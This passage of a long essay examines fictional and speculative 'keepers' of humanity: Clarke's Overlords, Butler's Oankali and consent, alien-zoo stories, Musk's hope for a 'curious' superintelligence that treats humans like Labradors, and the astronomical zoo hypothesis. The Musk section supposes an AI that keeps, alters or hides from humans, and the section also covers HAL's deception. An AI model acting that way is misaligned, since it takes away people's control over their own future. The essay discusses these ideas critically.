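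But Karellen is the only witness to the psychic danger, and in the same speech he admits that the Overlords' stay has rested on "a vast deception". He has also suppressed the research that might have confirmed or refuted him. The nuclear danger is easier to believe in, especially for a reader in 1953. But the real United States and Soviet Union got through the Cold War without a nuclear exchange, perhaps partly by luck. If a guardian had taken over in the 1950s, nobody would have learned that humanity could get through it unaided, and people would have credited the guardian with their survival.

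The comparison with a doctor also fails because of a detail in Karellen's speech. He says he must isolate the children because they could be destroyed by the people around them, "even by their parents". So the secrecy protected the transformation as well as people's peace of mind. The Overlords withheld the fact that people were most likely to act on, since couples who knew it in time could have decided not to have children or looked for a way to stop the change.

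The novel also leaves it unclear whether the children gain anything. Rodricks comes to think that joining the Overmind is better than the Overlords' endless servitude. But Clarke shows the transformed children only from outside, as Candelaria observes in *The Overlord's Burden*, and they say nothing to anyone. They could be entering a far richer life, or the Overmind could be consuming them.

Candelaria reads the novel as a defence of the British Empire, with the Overlords as idealised colonial officials. They govern in English and through existing institutions, as British administrators governed through local ones. Stormgren treasures Karellen's affection even though he compares it to a man's affection for an intelligent dog. Clarke himself likens people's unease to that of a cultured Indian under the Raj. Karellen calls himself "only a civil servant" carrying out a colonial policy he did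 not shape, and Candelaria objects that this lets him exercise a dictator's power without a dictator's guilt. Stormgren can complain to Karellen, but the Overmind set the policy, and nobody on Earth can contact it.

The colonial reading is persuasive on these points. But the novel may not vindicate empire, because Clarke can make the Overlords look good only by assuming that their subjects really are heading for disaster and that their officials are incorruptible and want to go home. Even then, their rule ends with every human dead or changed beyond recognition. Clarke also prefaced the paperback with a statement that the opinions in the book were not the author's.

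### The Oankali and the gene trade

Butler told an interviewer in 2000 that she had begun her trilogy in despair at talk of "winnable" nuclear wars during President Reagan's first term. In *Dawn*, Lilith Iyapo, a Black American woman, wakes in a locked room on a living spaceship about 250 years after a war between the superpowers. Aliens called the Oankali have picked up the few survivors, healed them and kept most of them asleep while making the Earth habitable again. They want Lilith to wake a group of people and prepare them to live in the wild.

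In return, the Oankali want human genes. They have a third sex, the ooloi, who can perceive and rearrange the genes of other living things. An ooloi assembles a child from the genetic material of its male and female partners. In a mixed family, the partners include both humans and Oankali, and the children, called constructs, inherit from both. The Oankali have traded genes with one species after another, and they compare their need to trade to the need to breathe. They especially prize the human capacity for cancer, because an ooloi that can control it can regrow lost limbs. Lilith's body is prone to the disease, which makes her unusually valuable to them.

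The Oankali sterilise every human they rescue. In *Adulthood Rites* (1988), the second novel, people on the restored Earth can join Oankali households and have construct children, or live in human villages and have none. Those who choose the villages call themselves resisters. They are free to farm, trade and quarrel, but their communities will die out because they cannot have children.

The Oankali justify this by pointing to an inherited flaw in humans. An Oankali named Jdahya tells Lilith that humans are both intelligent and hierarchical, always competing for rank, and that these traits are useful separately but lethal together. He says the hierarchical trait is much older, and that human intelligence came to serve it instead of guiding it. In a passage quoted by The Fantasy Hive (2021), Jdahya says that taking pride in this trait, or not noticing it, "was like ignoring cancer". The Oankali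 think that if people had children of their own again, they would eventually have another war.

The Oankali have a stronger case than Karellen does. Lilith does not have to take anyone's word for the danger, because the war killed nearly everyone she knew. But the Oankali claim that humans will inevitably destroy themselves, and one war shows only that this is possible. They base the claim on their reading of human DNA, which no human can check. They have also met many species, and Butler allows that they may be right.

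Even if the Oankali's diagnosis is right, their treatment goes well beyond it. A species with a dangerous hierarchical streak might need to be watched, disarmed, or changed in the genes responsible. The ooloi could presumably manage any of these, and none requires children who are part Oankali. The cure the Oankali prescribe, interbreeding, is what they were already travelling the galaxy to obtain before they had heard of humans. It also does damage that has nothing to do with human nature. In *Adulthood Rites*, Butler reveals that the Oankali settlements will grow into ships and eat much of the planet, leaving "less than the corpse of a world".

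### Consent when there is nowhere else to go

Jdahya promises Lilith that nobody will touch her without her consent, but the promise does not last. Lilith's partner, Joseph, agrees to touch the tentacle of an ooloi named Nikanj as a greeting. Nikanj drugs him and links its nervous system to his and Lilith's, which for the Oankali is sex. The next time, Nikanj tells him he has a choice. Joseph says no, and Nikanj answers that his body "has made a different choice". He struggles, and Nikanj holds on to him.

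Lindsay (2022), in *Octavia Butler's Dawn in the #MeToo Era*, argues that both encounters are rape and that Butler did not see them that way. Between the two scenes, Lilith stops a group of men from dragging a woman into a bedroom and says that nobody there has the right to use anybody else's body. Butler plainly condemns the men but writes Nikanj's persistence as a seduction. When Joseph stops struggling, the narrator says that he is ready to accept what he had wanted from the beginning. Lindsay takes this as Butler's endorsement. But the novel stays very close to Lilith's thoughts, so the judgement could be hers. By then she is deeply attached to Nikanj and has helped it both times. Joshua Burnett, whose 2020 essay was the first to give the subject full attention, suggests reading the book as a parable about the need for explicit consent.

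Whatever Butler intended, any keeper that can read bodies could use Nikanj's argument. Joseph may well feel desire, but he says that whatever he feels, he cannot give permission. People often want something and decide against it, and a refusal means nothing unless it can stop what is happening. Nikanj also gave him intense pleasure while he was drugged, which helped create the desire it claims to have found. Unlike Williamson's humanoids, Nikanj does not need surgery to win approval, because it can always claim that it already has it.

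Nikanj treats Lilith in much the same way at the end of *Dawn*. After another human kills Joseph, Nikanj makes her pregnant, without asking her, with a child built partly from Joseph's genes. It says she was ready but could never have said so.

Leaving also becomes harder over time, and although Lilith keeps going off by herself, she always comes back. Peppers (1995), in *Dialogic Origins and Alien Identities in Butler’s XENOGENESIS*, points out that humans who mate with the Oankali become physically dependent on being near their ooloi and can no longer bear to touch their human partners without one. A person who agreed freely at first would therefore be less free to change her mind each year.

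### Slavery, colonialism and the Mars colony

Peppers connects Lilith's position to the history of American slavery. Lilith wakes as a captive on a ship, and at first the Oankali refuse her anything to write with. She can have children only on her captors' terms, which Peppers compares to the "choice" of enslaved women whose owners had sexual access to them. Lilith decides that a captive owes her captors no courtesy beyond what self-preservation requires. She plans to teach her group enough to run away once they reach Earth.

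Dayal (2021), in *Octavia Butler and the Settler Colonial Speculative*, thinks critics have been too quick to read Butler's fiction as being about slavery. Butler made the same complaint about readings of another story, "Bloodchild". Dayal compares the Oankali to settlers in the Americas, who wanted land above all. The Oankali take the whole Earth, build over the ruins of its cities, and absorb people as individual members of households instead of dealing with them as nations. The colonial reading better explains what happens to the planet, though the slavery reading better explains what happens to Lilith's body.

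Dayal also applies the United Nations Genocide Convention of 1948, which covers measures intended to prevent births within a group. The Oankali certainly prevent births, but the Convention also requires an intent to destroy the group. The Oankali would deny that intent, since they believe they are preserving humanity in a better form. The resisters think a humanity made up entirely of constructs would be extinct. Critics are similarly divided. Donna Haraway admired the Oankali for their openness to difference, while Gerry Canavan called the story a plain retelling of the history of imperialism. Nanda (2024), in *Canonising the other*, allows that the forced interbreeding can also look like a well-meant rescue, depending on the observer's perspective.

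The Oankali do eventually offer humans a way out. Lilith's construct son, Akin, spends part of his childhood among resisters who bought him from kidnappers. The Oankali could have fetched him sooner but left him there to learn about humans, over his family's objections. He comes to believe that the resisters deserve a future, and he finds an argument the Oankali cannot easily dismiss. Whenever the Oankali trade genes, they keep one group of their own people, the Akjai, out of the exchange in case it goes wrong. Akin asks them to let humans have an Akjai too.

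Humans have no part in the decision. The Oankali deliberate through a living network that joins their ships and villages, and humans cannot enter it. Akin is still too young to use the network without help, so an adult Akjai has to speak for him. The majority agree to make Mars barely habitable and to restore the fertility of anyone who will go, though they remain certain that the colony will eventually destroy itself.

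Canavan compares the Mars plan with the removal of Native American nations to land west of the Mississippi, and Dayal calls the colony a reservation. The settlers can have human children and govern themselves, so Mars gives them a real exit, which the resister villages never did. But they have to give up the Earth, and they get the colony only because Akin grew up among them and cared what became of them. No human could have won it by arguing. Mars would also be a fair test of the Oankali diagnosis, since a few peaceful centuries there would count heavily against it, but Butler finished the trilogy without saying how the colony turned out.

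### Does a rescue give the rescuer a right to set terms?

The Oankali could answer most of these complaints by saying that everyone making them would otherwise be dead. They had no obligation to stop at Earth and would not have come without the gene trade. A life with construct children, or with none, is better than death by radiation. If it would have been acceptable for them to fly past, it seems odd to blame them for doing something that left every survivor better off.

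Maritime law has dealt with a similar argument, because the master of a ship in trouble will agree to almost anything. In an English case of 1903, a tug's master demanded "£1,000 or no rope" from a vessel dragging its anchor. The vessel's master accepted, and the court later cut the payment to £200. The International Convention on Salvage of 1989 lets a court set aside an agreement made under the influence of danger if its terms are unfair. It also provides that people owe nothing to a salvor who saves their lives. A rescuer can therefore claim a reasonable reward for saving a ship, but not whatever sum the people in danger would have agreed to pay to survive.

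The tug's master at least made an offer, whereas the Oankali sterilised people before telling them there was a trade. The Oankali could fairly have imposed the terms the rescue required, such as keeping everyone asleep until the Earth was safe, and perhaps keeping weapons away from people who had just fought a nuclear war. Once the survivors were awake and healthy, the emergency was over, and the Oankali needed to ask for anything further and be prepared to accept a refusal. The Overlords can similarly claim that they were entitled to stop a war, but this would not entitle them to decide in secret what the next generation will become.

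A bargain with such a guardian also protects only the part of humanity that the guardian wants. Karellen is interested in the children, and once they have changed he has nothing more to offer their parents. The Oankali value human genes and carry copies of people away on their ships, so they could continue with their plans even after the last resister died.

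## Humans on display: the alien zoo on page and screen

Clarke's Overlords and Butler's Oankali have plans for the human species. In a simpler kind of story, aliens capture one or two people to observe them. Four well-known examples appeared in the 1960s: "People Are Alike All Over" (1960), an episode of *The Twilight Zone*; "The Cage" (1965), the first pilot of *Star Trek*; Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968); and Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Slaughterhouse-Five* (1969).

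### What the keepers want

In "People Are Alike All Over", two astronauts crash on Mars. Marcusson, who believes that people are the same everywhere, dies of his injuries. His frightened companion, Conrad, opens the hatch and meets friendly Martians who look human and can read his mind. They give him a replica of a middle-class American home, and he relaxes until he notices that it has no windows and the doors won't open. Then a wall slides aside, and he sees a crowd watching him through bars. A sign labels him an "Earth Creature in his native habitat". Conrad grips the bars and shouts to his dead friend that he was right, since Martians cage strange animals just as people do. A Martian woman who had befriended him leaves in distress without letting him out.

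The Martians want Conrad only for display, so he doesn't have to do anything for them. The aliens in *Slaughterhouse-Five*, from the planet Tralfamadore, want to be entertained. They kidnap Billy Pilgrim, an American optometrist who survived the bombing of Dresden as a prisoner of war, and exhibit him naked in a dome, where crowds watch him eat, wash and use the lavatory. They also kidnap a film actress to be his mate. When a spectator asks whether he is happy, Billy answers that he is about as happy as he was on Earth. The Tralfamadorians believe that every moment is fixed and that free will is an idea found only on Earth. Billy comes to agree, so he sees no point in resisting.

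Vonnegut leaves open whether Billy imagines all this, since Billy once read a science fiction novel with almost the same plot. In that invented novel, the keepers give two human captives a telephone and a board of stock prices, and tell them they have a fortune invested on Earth. The equipment is fake, but it makes the captives cheer, sulk and tear their hair, which gives the crowd a better show. A keeper that wants amusement may therefore have a reason to keep people agitated.

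The keepers in *2001* want knowledge. Near the end of the film, the astronaut David Bowman finds himself in an elegant bedroom, where he grows old, dies and turns into a glowing foetus. Kubrick called this room a "human zoo" in an interview from 1968 and 1969, printed in Gelmis's *The Film Director as Superstar*. He explained it more fully by telephone to a Japanese journalist in 1980, in a recording that surfaced in 2018 (transcribed in Open Culture, 2018). Kubrick said that godlike beings without physical form keep Bowman there to study him, and that he has no sense of time. When they have finished, they turn him into a superior being and send him back to Earth. Nobody asks Bowman whether he wants to be transformed, and he never protests.

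The Talosians of "The Cage" live underground on a ruined planet and can make people see and feel whatever they choose. They lure a starship with a false distress call and capture its captain, Christopher Pike. They want him to have children with Vina, the only survivor of an earlier crash, so that a race of human slaves can resettle the surface.

### Habitats built from a mistaken idea of human life

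In each story the keepers try to make the captive comfortable and get something wrong. The Tralfamadorians furnish Billy's dome from a Sears Roebuck warehouse, and his television has a picture of two cowboys stuck to the screen. Kubrick told the journalist Yaoi that Bowman's room was deliberately made an inaccurate copy of French architecture, to suggest that the aliens had some idea of what Bowman might find pretty but weren't sure. He compared the aliens to zoo staff who try to give animals what they think is a natural environment. In Clarke's novel of *2001*, the aliens copied the room from television broadcasts, and the food is edible but unlike anything on Earth.

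The Talosians make the most serious mistake. Although they can copy any setting from Pike's memory, they had never seen a human when they found Vina badly injured. They saved her life but put her body back together wrongly, and she looks healthy only because they maintain an illusion.

A superintelligence that had learned from human books, films and medical records would probably not make mistakes like these. But the Martians in *The Twilight Zone* could read Conrad's mind and still gave him a house he couldn't leave. They knew enough about him to copy his furniture, and presumably enough to know that he would hate being caged. Knowing more would have helped them improve the exhibit, but it would not have given them a reason to release him.

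### Why the Talosians let their captives go

The Talosians tempt Pike with Vina as a princess to rescue, a companion at a picnic on a farm on Earth, and a dancing girl. He refuses to settle for any of it. He discovers that they cannot read his mind through strong hatred, and uses this to seize one of them. His first officer then sets her weapon to explode, because she would rather everyone died than live as slaves. The Talosians study the ship's records and conclude that humans hate even pleasant captivity too much to be useful. They let the crew go, although they expect their own civilisation to die out as a result.

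The threat works because the Talosians need live humans who will work and raise children. The Martians would lose much less if Conrad starved himself, since they could still display his body. The threat also works only because the Talosians fail to prevent it. A stronger keeper could take the weapon away, or breed captives who had never known anything else. Williamson's humanoids would operate on Pike to make him content in captivity.

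Gene Roddenberry, who wrote "The Cage", had a practical reason to give his captives this power. He was trying to sell a series, so its hero had to be back on the bridge by the end of the hour. Rod Serling, who wrote the script about Conrad, didn't have this constraint, because *The Twilight Zone* had new characters every week. The difference between their endings may reflect the formats of the two shows more than any disagreement about captivity.

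Roddenberry also flatters his audience by having the human hatred of captivity save Pike. That hatred is real, but it has rarely been enough to make slave owners give up. Slavery lasted for centuries in many societies, and most enslaved people chose to stay alive and raise families, even while many of them resisted. A keeper that read all of human history would find plenty of evidence that people can be held captive.

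Pike's refusal also depends on his alternatives. Vina chooses to stay because without the illusion she would live in her damaged body. The network rejected the pilot, and Roddenberry reused most of it in a two-part episode, "The Menagerie" (1966). In the new story, an accident has left Pike paralysed and unable to speak. The Talosians no longer want slaves, and he agrees to go back and live in their illusions.

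### Musk's Labradors and the curious AI

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, has repeatedly compared future humans to animals. He made the best-known comparison in StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, a radio interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Musk describes an AI that keeps reprogramming itself to become smarter, and says that people will be like a pet Labrador "if we're lucky". According to *Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like ‘labradors’* (Siegel, 2015), Tyson added that the machines might breed docile humans and get rid of violent ones.

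Musk's wording is close to the remark about pets attributed to Minsky in 1970. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had also imagined a time "when we will be to robots what dogs are to humans", a line reprinted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*. Musk did not explain to Tyson why a superintelligence would want a pet. He was more worried about what it would try to maximise, and warned that a machine told to make people happy might kill the unhappy ones and inject the rest with dopamine.

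When Musk introduced xAI in a live discussion on Twitter in July 2023, he said that a "maximally curious" AI that also sought the truth would probably be the safest kind, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". Fortune (2023) reported that he also said humans are probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined. A later article in Fortune (2023) quotes his prediction that such an AI would be "pro-humanity".

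Musk made both comparisons again in 2026. *马斯克发出惊人预言* (快科技, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, summarises his interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, which aired in October. He said that a superintelligence might have no interest in ruling people, just as people don't usually interfere with chimpanzees in the forest. He still hoped that a curious one would want to see humanity continue and spread to other planets. In November, Axios reported that he had "recently reiterated" the view that humans will be like pet Labradors (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Being Against Handoverism*).

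A pet, a wild chimpanzee and a fascinating subject of research have very different prospects. People choose a Labrador for its company and breed it to suit them. They mostly ignore wild chimpanzees, which are nonetheless endangered, largely because people clear their forests and hunt them. An indifferent superintelligence could destroy people in the same way, without wanting to rule them. Musk's argument therefore depends on the AI being curious about humans in particular.

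One of his own guesses makes this harder to believe. On a podcast in early December, described in 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落* (2026), Musk suggested that aliens may avoid Earth because they find humans too primitive. He imagined a boat passing an island of chimpanzees, whose passengers take one look and move on because there is nothing to discuss. If that is how a far superior mind would normally react, developers can't rely on intelligence to make an AI interested in people. They would have to train the interest in, and a developer who could do that reliably could probably train the AI to care about people's welfare instead, which would be much safer. (Musk also suggested on the podcast that humans could serve as a backup in case digital minds prove unreliable, a reason that doesn't depend on anyone finding them interesting.)

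### Would curiosity keep people alive?

Musk's comparison with asteroids sets a low standard. People may find a meadow more interesting than bare rock and still build a laboratory on it. A superintelligence could likewise use the Earth's matter and energy for something it finds more interesting than humans, such as a society of new minds.

Even an AI that was fascinated by humans might not need many of them. It would already have their books, films, messages and medical records. For anything that required living people, a small sample might be enough. Suppose a particular variant makes up one in every hundred copies of a human gene. A random group of 500 people carries 1,000 copies, so the chance that the group lacks the variant is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. The other eight billion people would mainly add rarer variants. The fictional keepers who want only to look at people keep even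 fewer. The Martians and Kubrick's beings keep one man each, and the Tralfamadorians keep a couple. The AI in the physicist Max Tegmark's "zookeeper" scenario also keeps only some humans.

Curiosity about a species can even help to destroy it. In 1844, fishermen on an island off Iceland killed the last known breeding pair of great auks, a flightless seabird, for a dealer who wanted specimens. Collectors had become keener to own the bird as it became rarer.

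A curious keeper might also change its subjects. Kubrick's beings change Bowman after studying him, and people have changed Labradors through breeding. About a quarter of Labradors carry a mutation that makes them hungrier. It is much more common in those bred as assistance dogs, perhaps because a hungry dog is easier to train with treats. Humans altered in a similar way might be friendlier or easier to study, and a keeper could consider this a way of preserving them.

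An interest in people does not imply kindness towards them either. A researcher who wants to know how people cope with famine learns more by starving some of them than by feeding everyone. Dazed (2023) responded to Musk's plan by pointing out that humans are very curious about nature but have still destroyed rainforests, wiped out species and driven captive orcas close to insanity.

Musk has cited *2001* in support of his approach. According to 新智元's *马斯克：人类在ASI面前是黑猩猩，未来所有钱和工作都将清零！*, he told Isaacson that the ship's computer, HAL, becomes murderous because its makers ordered it both to complete the mission and to hide the truth from the crew. He thinks an AI that seeks the truth would be saner. He may well be right about HAL, but the superior minds at the end of the film have the curiosity Musk wants, and they still keep a man in a bedroom until they have finished with him.

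Musk's argument is more convincing if the AI wants novelty. A record contains nothing that happens after it is made, and 500 people could preserve most common genes but could not support thousands of languages, several film industries and a few rival schools of physics. To predict what billions of other people would write and invent, a simulation might have to reproduce their minds so closely that the simulated people were conscious too, and the AI would then still be keeping a human civilisation, inside a computer. If the only way to find out what humanity will do next is to let it happen, a curious AI has a reason to keep a large population and leave it fairly free. Musk seems to have something like this in mind when he hopes that an AI will want to see what people become.

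How well an AI's interest in novelty would protect humans depends on how original they seem to a far greater mind. Musk told Isaacson that digital intelligence might one day amount to a million times all biological intelligence. If new ideas came in proportion, humans would supply about one in a million of them. That could still be enough to interest the AI, since human scientists spend whole careers on obscure beetles. But a war or a new religion is as novel as a long peace, so an AI that valued novelty would have no reason to prevent a massacre unless it threatened the supply of novelty. The AI would have good reason to stay hidden, though, because people who knew they were being watched would behave differently.

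## The zoo hypothesis: aliens who watch and stay away

Most alien keepers in fiction eventually reveal themselves, but some astronomers have proposed a keeper that never does, as an answer to the Fermi paradox. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" in a conversation at Los Alamos in 1950. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the question. Planets are common, the laws of nature that allowed life on Earth hold everywhere, and life appeared early in Earth's history. The Galaxy's rocky planets are about 7 billion years old on average, while Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce a species with advanced technology. If other planets took as long, their inhabitants would have an average head start of 2.5 billion years. The Galaxy is only about 100,000 light-years across, so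 a spacecraft travelling at one per cent of the speed of light could cross it in 10 million years. Yet nobody has found any trace of visitors.

### Ball's wilderness area

In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the radio astronomer John Ball suggested that aliens are avoiding humans on purpose and have "set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo". He accepted the usual assumptions of people who search for alien signals, which Universe Today lists: life emerges wherever conditions are right, many places have the right conditions, and aliens exist without humans being aware of them. He rejected the further assumption that the aliens want to talk.

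Ball's model was the nature reserve, land that people set aside so other species can live with little human interference. In a perfect reserve, the animals would not know that they had keepers. In a passage quoted in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (Nielsen, 2015), Ball predicted that humans will never find the aliens, because the aliens do not want to be found and have the technology to make sure of it.

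*Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Ball, 1985) later ranked the possible answers to Fermi's question. In five of its ten categories, the aliens know about humans but are not trying to talk to them.

| Aliens' interest in humans | What they do |
|---|---|
| None | Ignore humans, who pose no threat and have nothing they want |
| Slight | Let a few of their scientists study humans discreetly |
| Considerable | Study humans in detail but inconspicuously |
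| Active | Study humans and occasionally dabble in their affairs |
| Experimental | Keep humans as an experiment in a laboratory |

Ball applied the term "zoo hypothesis" to both kinds of hidden study. He thought aliens probably ignore humans, but noted that this answer is unpopular because people like to feel important. He had raised the laboratory version in 1973 and called it morbid and grotesque. In 1985 he placed both dabbling and the laboratory version outside science, because aliens who interfere on Earth could also interfere with the experiments people might use to detect them.

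Ball also explained why well-meaning aliens might hide. He cited Thomas Kuiper and Mark Morris, who argued in 1977 that full access to a superior civilisation's knowledge would abort humanity's development. Ball said he would rather discover something new than be "a perpetual pupil". If he is right, a keeper would have to conceal itself completely to spare people the discouragement that Gay feels in Williamson's story.

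### Owned worlds and museum worlds

Charles Fort, an American collector of unexplained reports, gave a cruder version of the idea in *The Book of the Damned* (1919). He wonders why beings from other worlds never come to Earth openly, and answers, "I think we're property." He imagines that other worlds once fought over Earth and that one of them now owns it, with "all others warned off". He compares humans to pigs, geese and cattle, which nobody would try to educate. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since the same chapter describes tiny visitors who may have come to hunt mice. But Fort noticed a difficulty that later troubled Ball's readers. If aliens stay away for moral reasons, he wrote, "there must be some degraded ones among them", who would presumably come anyway unless an owner kept them out.

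The British novelist Olaf Stapledon described a gentler arrangement in *Star Maker* (1937). The Symbiotics, an ancient partnership of two alien species, find less advanced peoples on nearby worlds and hide from them to preserve their independence of mind. The Symbiotics mine uninhabited planets close by and secretly use telepathy to help the natives through their worst crises. Once a people has built a just society and begun exploring its neighbouring planets, the Symbiotics reveal themselves and welcome it as an equal.

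Some peoples in *Star Maker* never get that far. The Symbiotics leave them alone for scientific interest, "as we preserve wild animals in national parks", and calmly watch for aeons as civilisation rises, destroys itself in war and rises again. This is harder to defend than the secrecy on the other worlds, since Stapledon has told the reader that these peoples cannot advance any further. Leaving them alone protects no future independence, and the Symbiotics could presumably stop the wars without harming anything except their own research.

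The best-known rule of this kind is the Prime Directive of *Star Trek*, which is unrelated to the Prime Directive that Williamson's humanoids obey. It forbids the United Federation of Planets from interfering with the natural development of other civilisations, especially those that cannot yet travel faster than light. Free Astronomy Magazine (2024) compares it with the zoo hypothesis and traces it to Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in matters that are essentially a state's own business. Captain Kirk bends or breaks the Directive in several episodes, although he has sworn to uphold it and believes in it.

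### The interdict and the planetarium

Martyn Fogg's interdict hypothesis, a later version published in 1987, tries to explain how the zoo came about and how it works. Fogg used a computer model of how the first civilisations would spread. His results suggested that they had filled the Galaxy before the Earth formed, so the Solar System has always lain in somebody's territory. He argued that with no empty space left to settle, civilisations would come to value knowledge above land. A planet where life develops undisturbed is a source of new knowledge, so they would agree to leave it alone for selfish as well as moral reasons.

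In 2001, the science fiction writer Stephen Baxter proposed the planetarium hypothesis, which says that the empty sky might be a virtual reality built around humanity by a very advanced civilisation. He used physics to estimate the energy this would take, and concluded that a civilisation controlling the energy of a whole galaxy could produce a perfect simulation for humans as they are now, but not for a human culture spread over about 100 light-years. Baxter's zoo would therefore fail if humans explored far enough, unless the civilisation running it stopped them from travelling.

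### One dissenter is enough

A single radio message could end the zoo, so the hypothesis depends on *uniformity of motive*, the assumption that every alien civilisation able to contact Earth follows the same rule against doing so. Suppose there are *N* such civilisations, each deciding independently and keeping the rule with probability 0.99. The chance that all of them keep it is 0.99^*N*, which is about 0.37 for 100 civilisations and about 0.00004 for 1,000. For 1,000 civilisations to have an even chance of all keeping the rule, each would have to be about 99.93 per cent reliable. Each civilisation would also have to control its own dissidents, since one faction with a transmitter could end the zoo.

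Ball thought that intelligent life might be almost everywhere, which makes *N* large. A large *N* makes the silence puzzling, but it also makes his explanation of the silence less likely.

The rule also has to last. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo hypothesis …*, point out that it may have had to hold since the first civilisation began to colonise the Galaxy. In a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024), they say this could be billions of years. If even a single civilisation had a 99 per cent chance of keeping its policy through each million years, its chance of keeping it for a billion would again be only 0.00004.

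The astronomer Amri Wandel has suggested that aliens may care only about technological societies, in which case they have had to hide for a few thousand years at most, or perhaps a few hundred. A shorter period of hiding is easier to explain, but this leaves open why nobody settled the Earth when it had only microbes. Ball might have replied that advanced aliens have no use for planets, since he wrote that an Earthlike planet is to them "what an empty eggshell is to a bird".

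The calculation also assumes that civilisations decide independently. They might instead converge on restraint, because any species too aggressive to practise it would destroy itself before reaching other stars. But a species can learn not to destroy itself without learning to leave others alone. Stapledon's galaxy also contains "mad worlds" that are peaceful and highly organised at home but cross space to impose their culture on everyone they meet, in the sincere belief that they are helping.

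### Could one early civilisation enforce the rule?

Fort's idea of an owner who warns off the rest has a respectable modern version. Ronald Bracewell, a pioneer of the search for alien probes, suggested that the first advanced civilisation might claim the Galaxy and set the rules for everyone who came later. If it could enforce those rules, *N* would no longer matter, and the chance of a zoo would be the chance that this civilisation wanted one. In 2011 Thomas Hair supported the idea with a simple statistical model, in which the first civilisation might be alone for up to 300 million years. That would give it time to teach its customs to the next civilisation, which could pass them on.

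Duncan Forgan, an astrophysicist then at Edinburgh, objected that Hair had considered time but not distance. In *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011), he asked whether each civilisation could get a signal to the next before that one learned to receive it. He measured this with a quantity *H* = *c*²*T*² − *d*², where *T* is the time between the appearance of the two civilisations, *d* is the distance between them and *c* is the speed of light. If a newcomer appears 30,000 light-years away and 20,000 years later, *H* is negative. The older civilisation's signal arrives 10,000 years too late, when the newcomer has already developed its own customs about contact.

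In his simpler model, Forgan placed between 100 and 10,000 civilisations at random in a flat ring around the centre of the Galaxy, 7 to 9 kiloparsecs out (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light-years). Their arrival times followed a bell curve with a mean of 13 billion years and a standard deviation of between 650 million and 1.5 billion years. He ran each of five versions 10,000 times. *H* kept switching between positive and negative, so the chain of teaching broke repeatedly.

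Forgan's second model used 30 simulated galaxies with more realistic stars and planets. At least one link still broke in every run when he made complex life rare, and the chain hardly formed at all when he made it common. He concluded that the zoo hypothesis is a "soft" solution, one that needs special conditions. A single civilisation could repair every break if it arose early and lasted an extremely long time, but he considered this improbable.

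These results probably overstate the case against the zoo hypothesis in a sparsely inhabited galaxy. Forgan reads an *H* of about 2,000 as roughly 50 million years of advance signalling. Light travels about 307 kiloparsecs in a million years, so in his units the correct figure is about 150,000 years. If the same error affects the rest of his calculations, links break less often than he found. A signal can cross his whole ring in less than 60,000 years, so two civilisations can miss each other's signals only if they arise at almost the same time. With 100 civilisations and the widest spread of dates, the chance that even one link breaks is roughly 6 per cent. With 10,000 civilisations, hundreds of links would still break, so his objection holds in the crowded galaxy that Ball had in mind.

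A late signal also matters less if the older civilisation is prepared to use force. A newcomer that had spent 10,000 years forming its own views on contact would still be helpless against a neighbour 100 million years ahead. Forgan tested whether civilisations could share a culture, not whether one of them could make the others obey.

Forgan's later study, *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), counted how many separate groups of civilisations would form. Each group has a founder, and a later civilisation joins if the founder's signal reaches it in time and both survive long enough to communicate. When civilisations lasted 100,000 years on average and their arrival dates had a standard deviation of 100 million years, nearly every civilisation formed its own group until there were more than 300 civilisations. With a standard deviation of a million years and more than 1,000 civilisations,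 the number of groups fell to about three. With 500 civilisations, a single Galactic Club formed only if the average lifetime exceeded about 250,000 years. Forgan concluded that a club generally needs civilisations that last several million years and arise close together in time, and that the Galaxy more probably contains several "Galactic Cliques".

A few cliques would be much less of a problem for the zoo hypothesis than 1,000 independent civilisations. If there were three, each enforcing one policy on its members and each favouring silence with probability 0.99, the zoo would hold with probability 0.97. But Forgan expects cliques to have very different outlooks. If each were as likely to favour contact as silence, the probability would be one in eight. He allows that Earth may lie inside one conservative clique's territory, but stars orbit the Galaxy at different rates, so the Sun would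 have many different neighbours over billions of years.

Forgan thinks that if a single rule does cover the Galaxy, some cliques of civilisations have most likely imposed it on others by political or military means. A correspondent quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) points out that a civilisation that is attacked is likely to fight back. If that civilisation already controls many star systems, those enforcing the rule would have to fight a very large war without anyone on Earth noticing.

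### Looking for keepers who hide

If the keepers are as capable as Ball supposed, we should fail to find them, as he predicted. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, separate testable versions of the hypothesis from untestable ones. They compare the untestable versions, in which aliens deliberately hide, to religious faith, because a believer can explain any failure to find the aliens by crediting them with whatever power is needed. In their testable version, probes between 1 and 10 metres across make no effort to hide and have gone unnoticed because space is big.

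They then calculate how confident we can be that a region contains no such probes. Suppose the odds were even before any search, and people have since searched a fraction *f* of the region closely enough to spot a probe and found none. The probability that the region contains none is then 1/(2 − *f*). The fractions below are their estimates from 2011.

| Region | Fraction searched | Probability that it contains no probe |
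|---|---|---|
| Earth | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.77 to 1.0 |
| Moon | up to 0.5 | up to 0.67 |
| Mars | up to 0.1 | up to 0.53 |
| Asteroid and Kuiper belts | up to 0.001 | 0.50 |

The search had barely changed the even starting odds for the asteroid and Kuiper belts. A thorough search would be worth doing, but it would test only part of Ball's idea. An unhidden probe could come from an alien observer with no policy of leaving humans alone, and finding no probes would be compatible with keepers who hide well.

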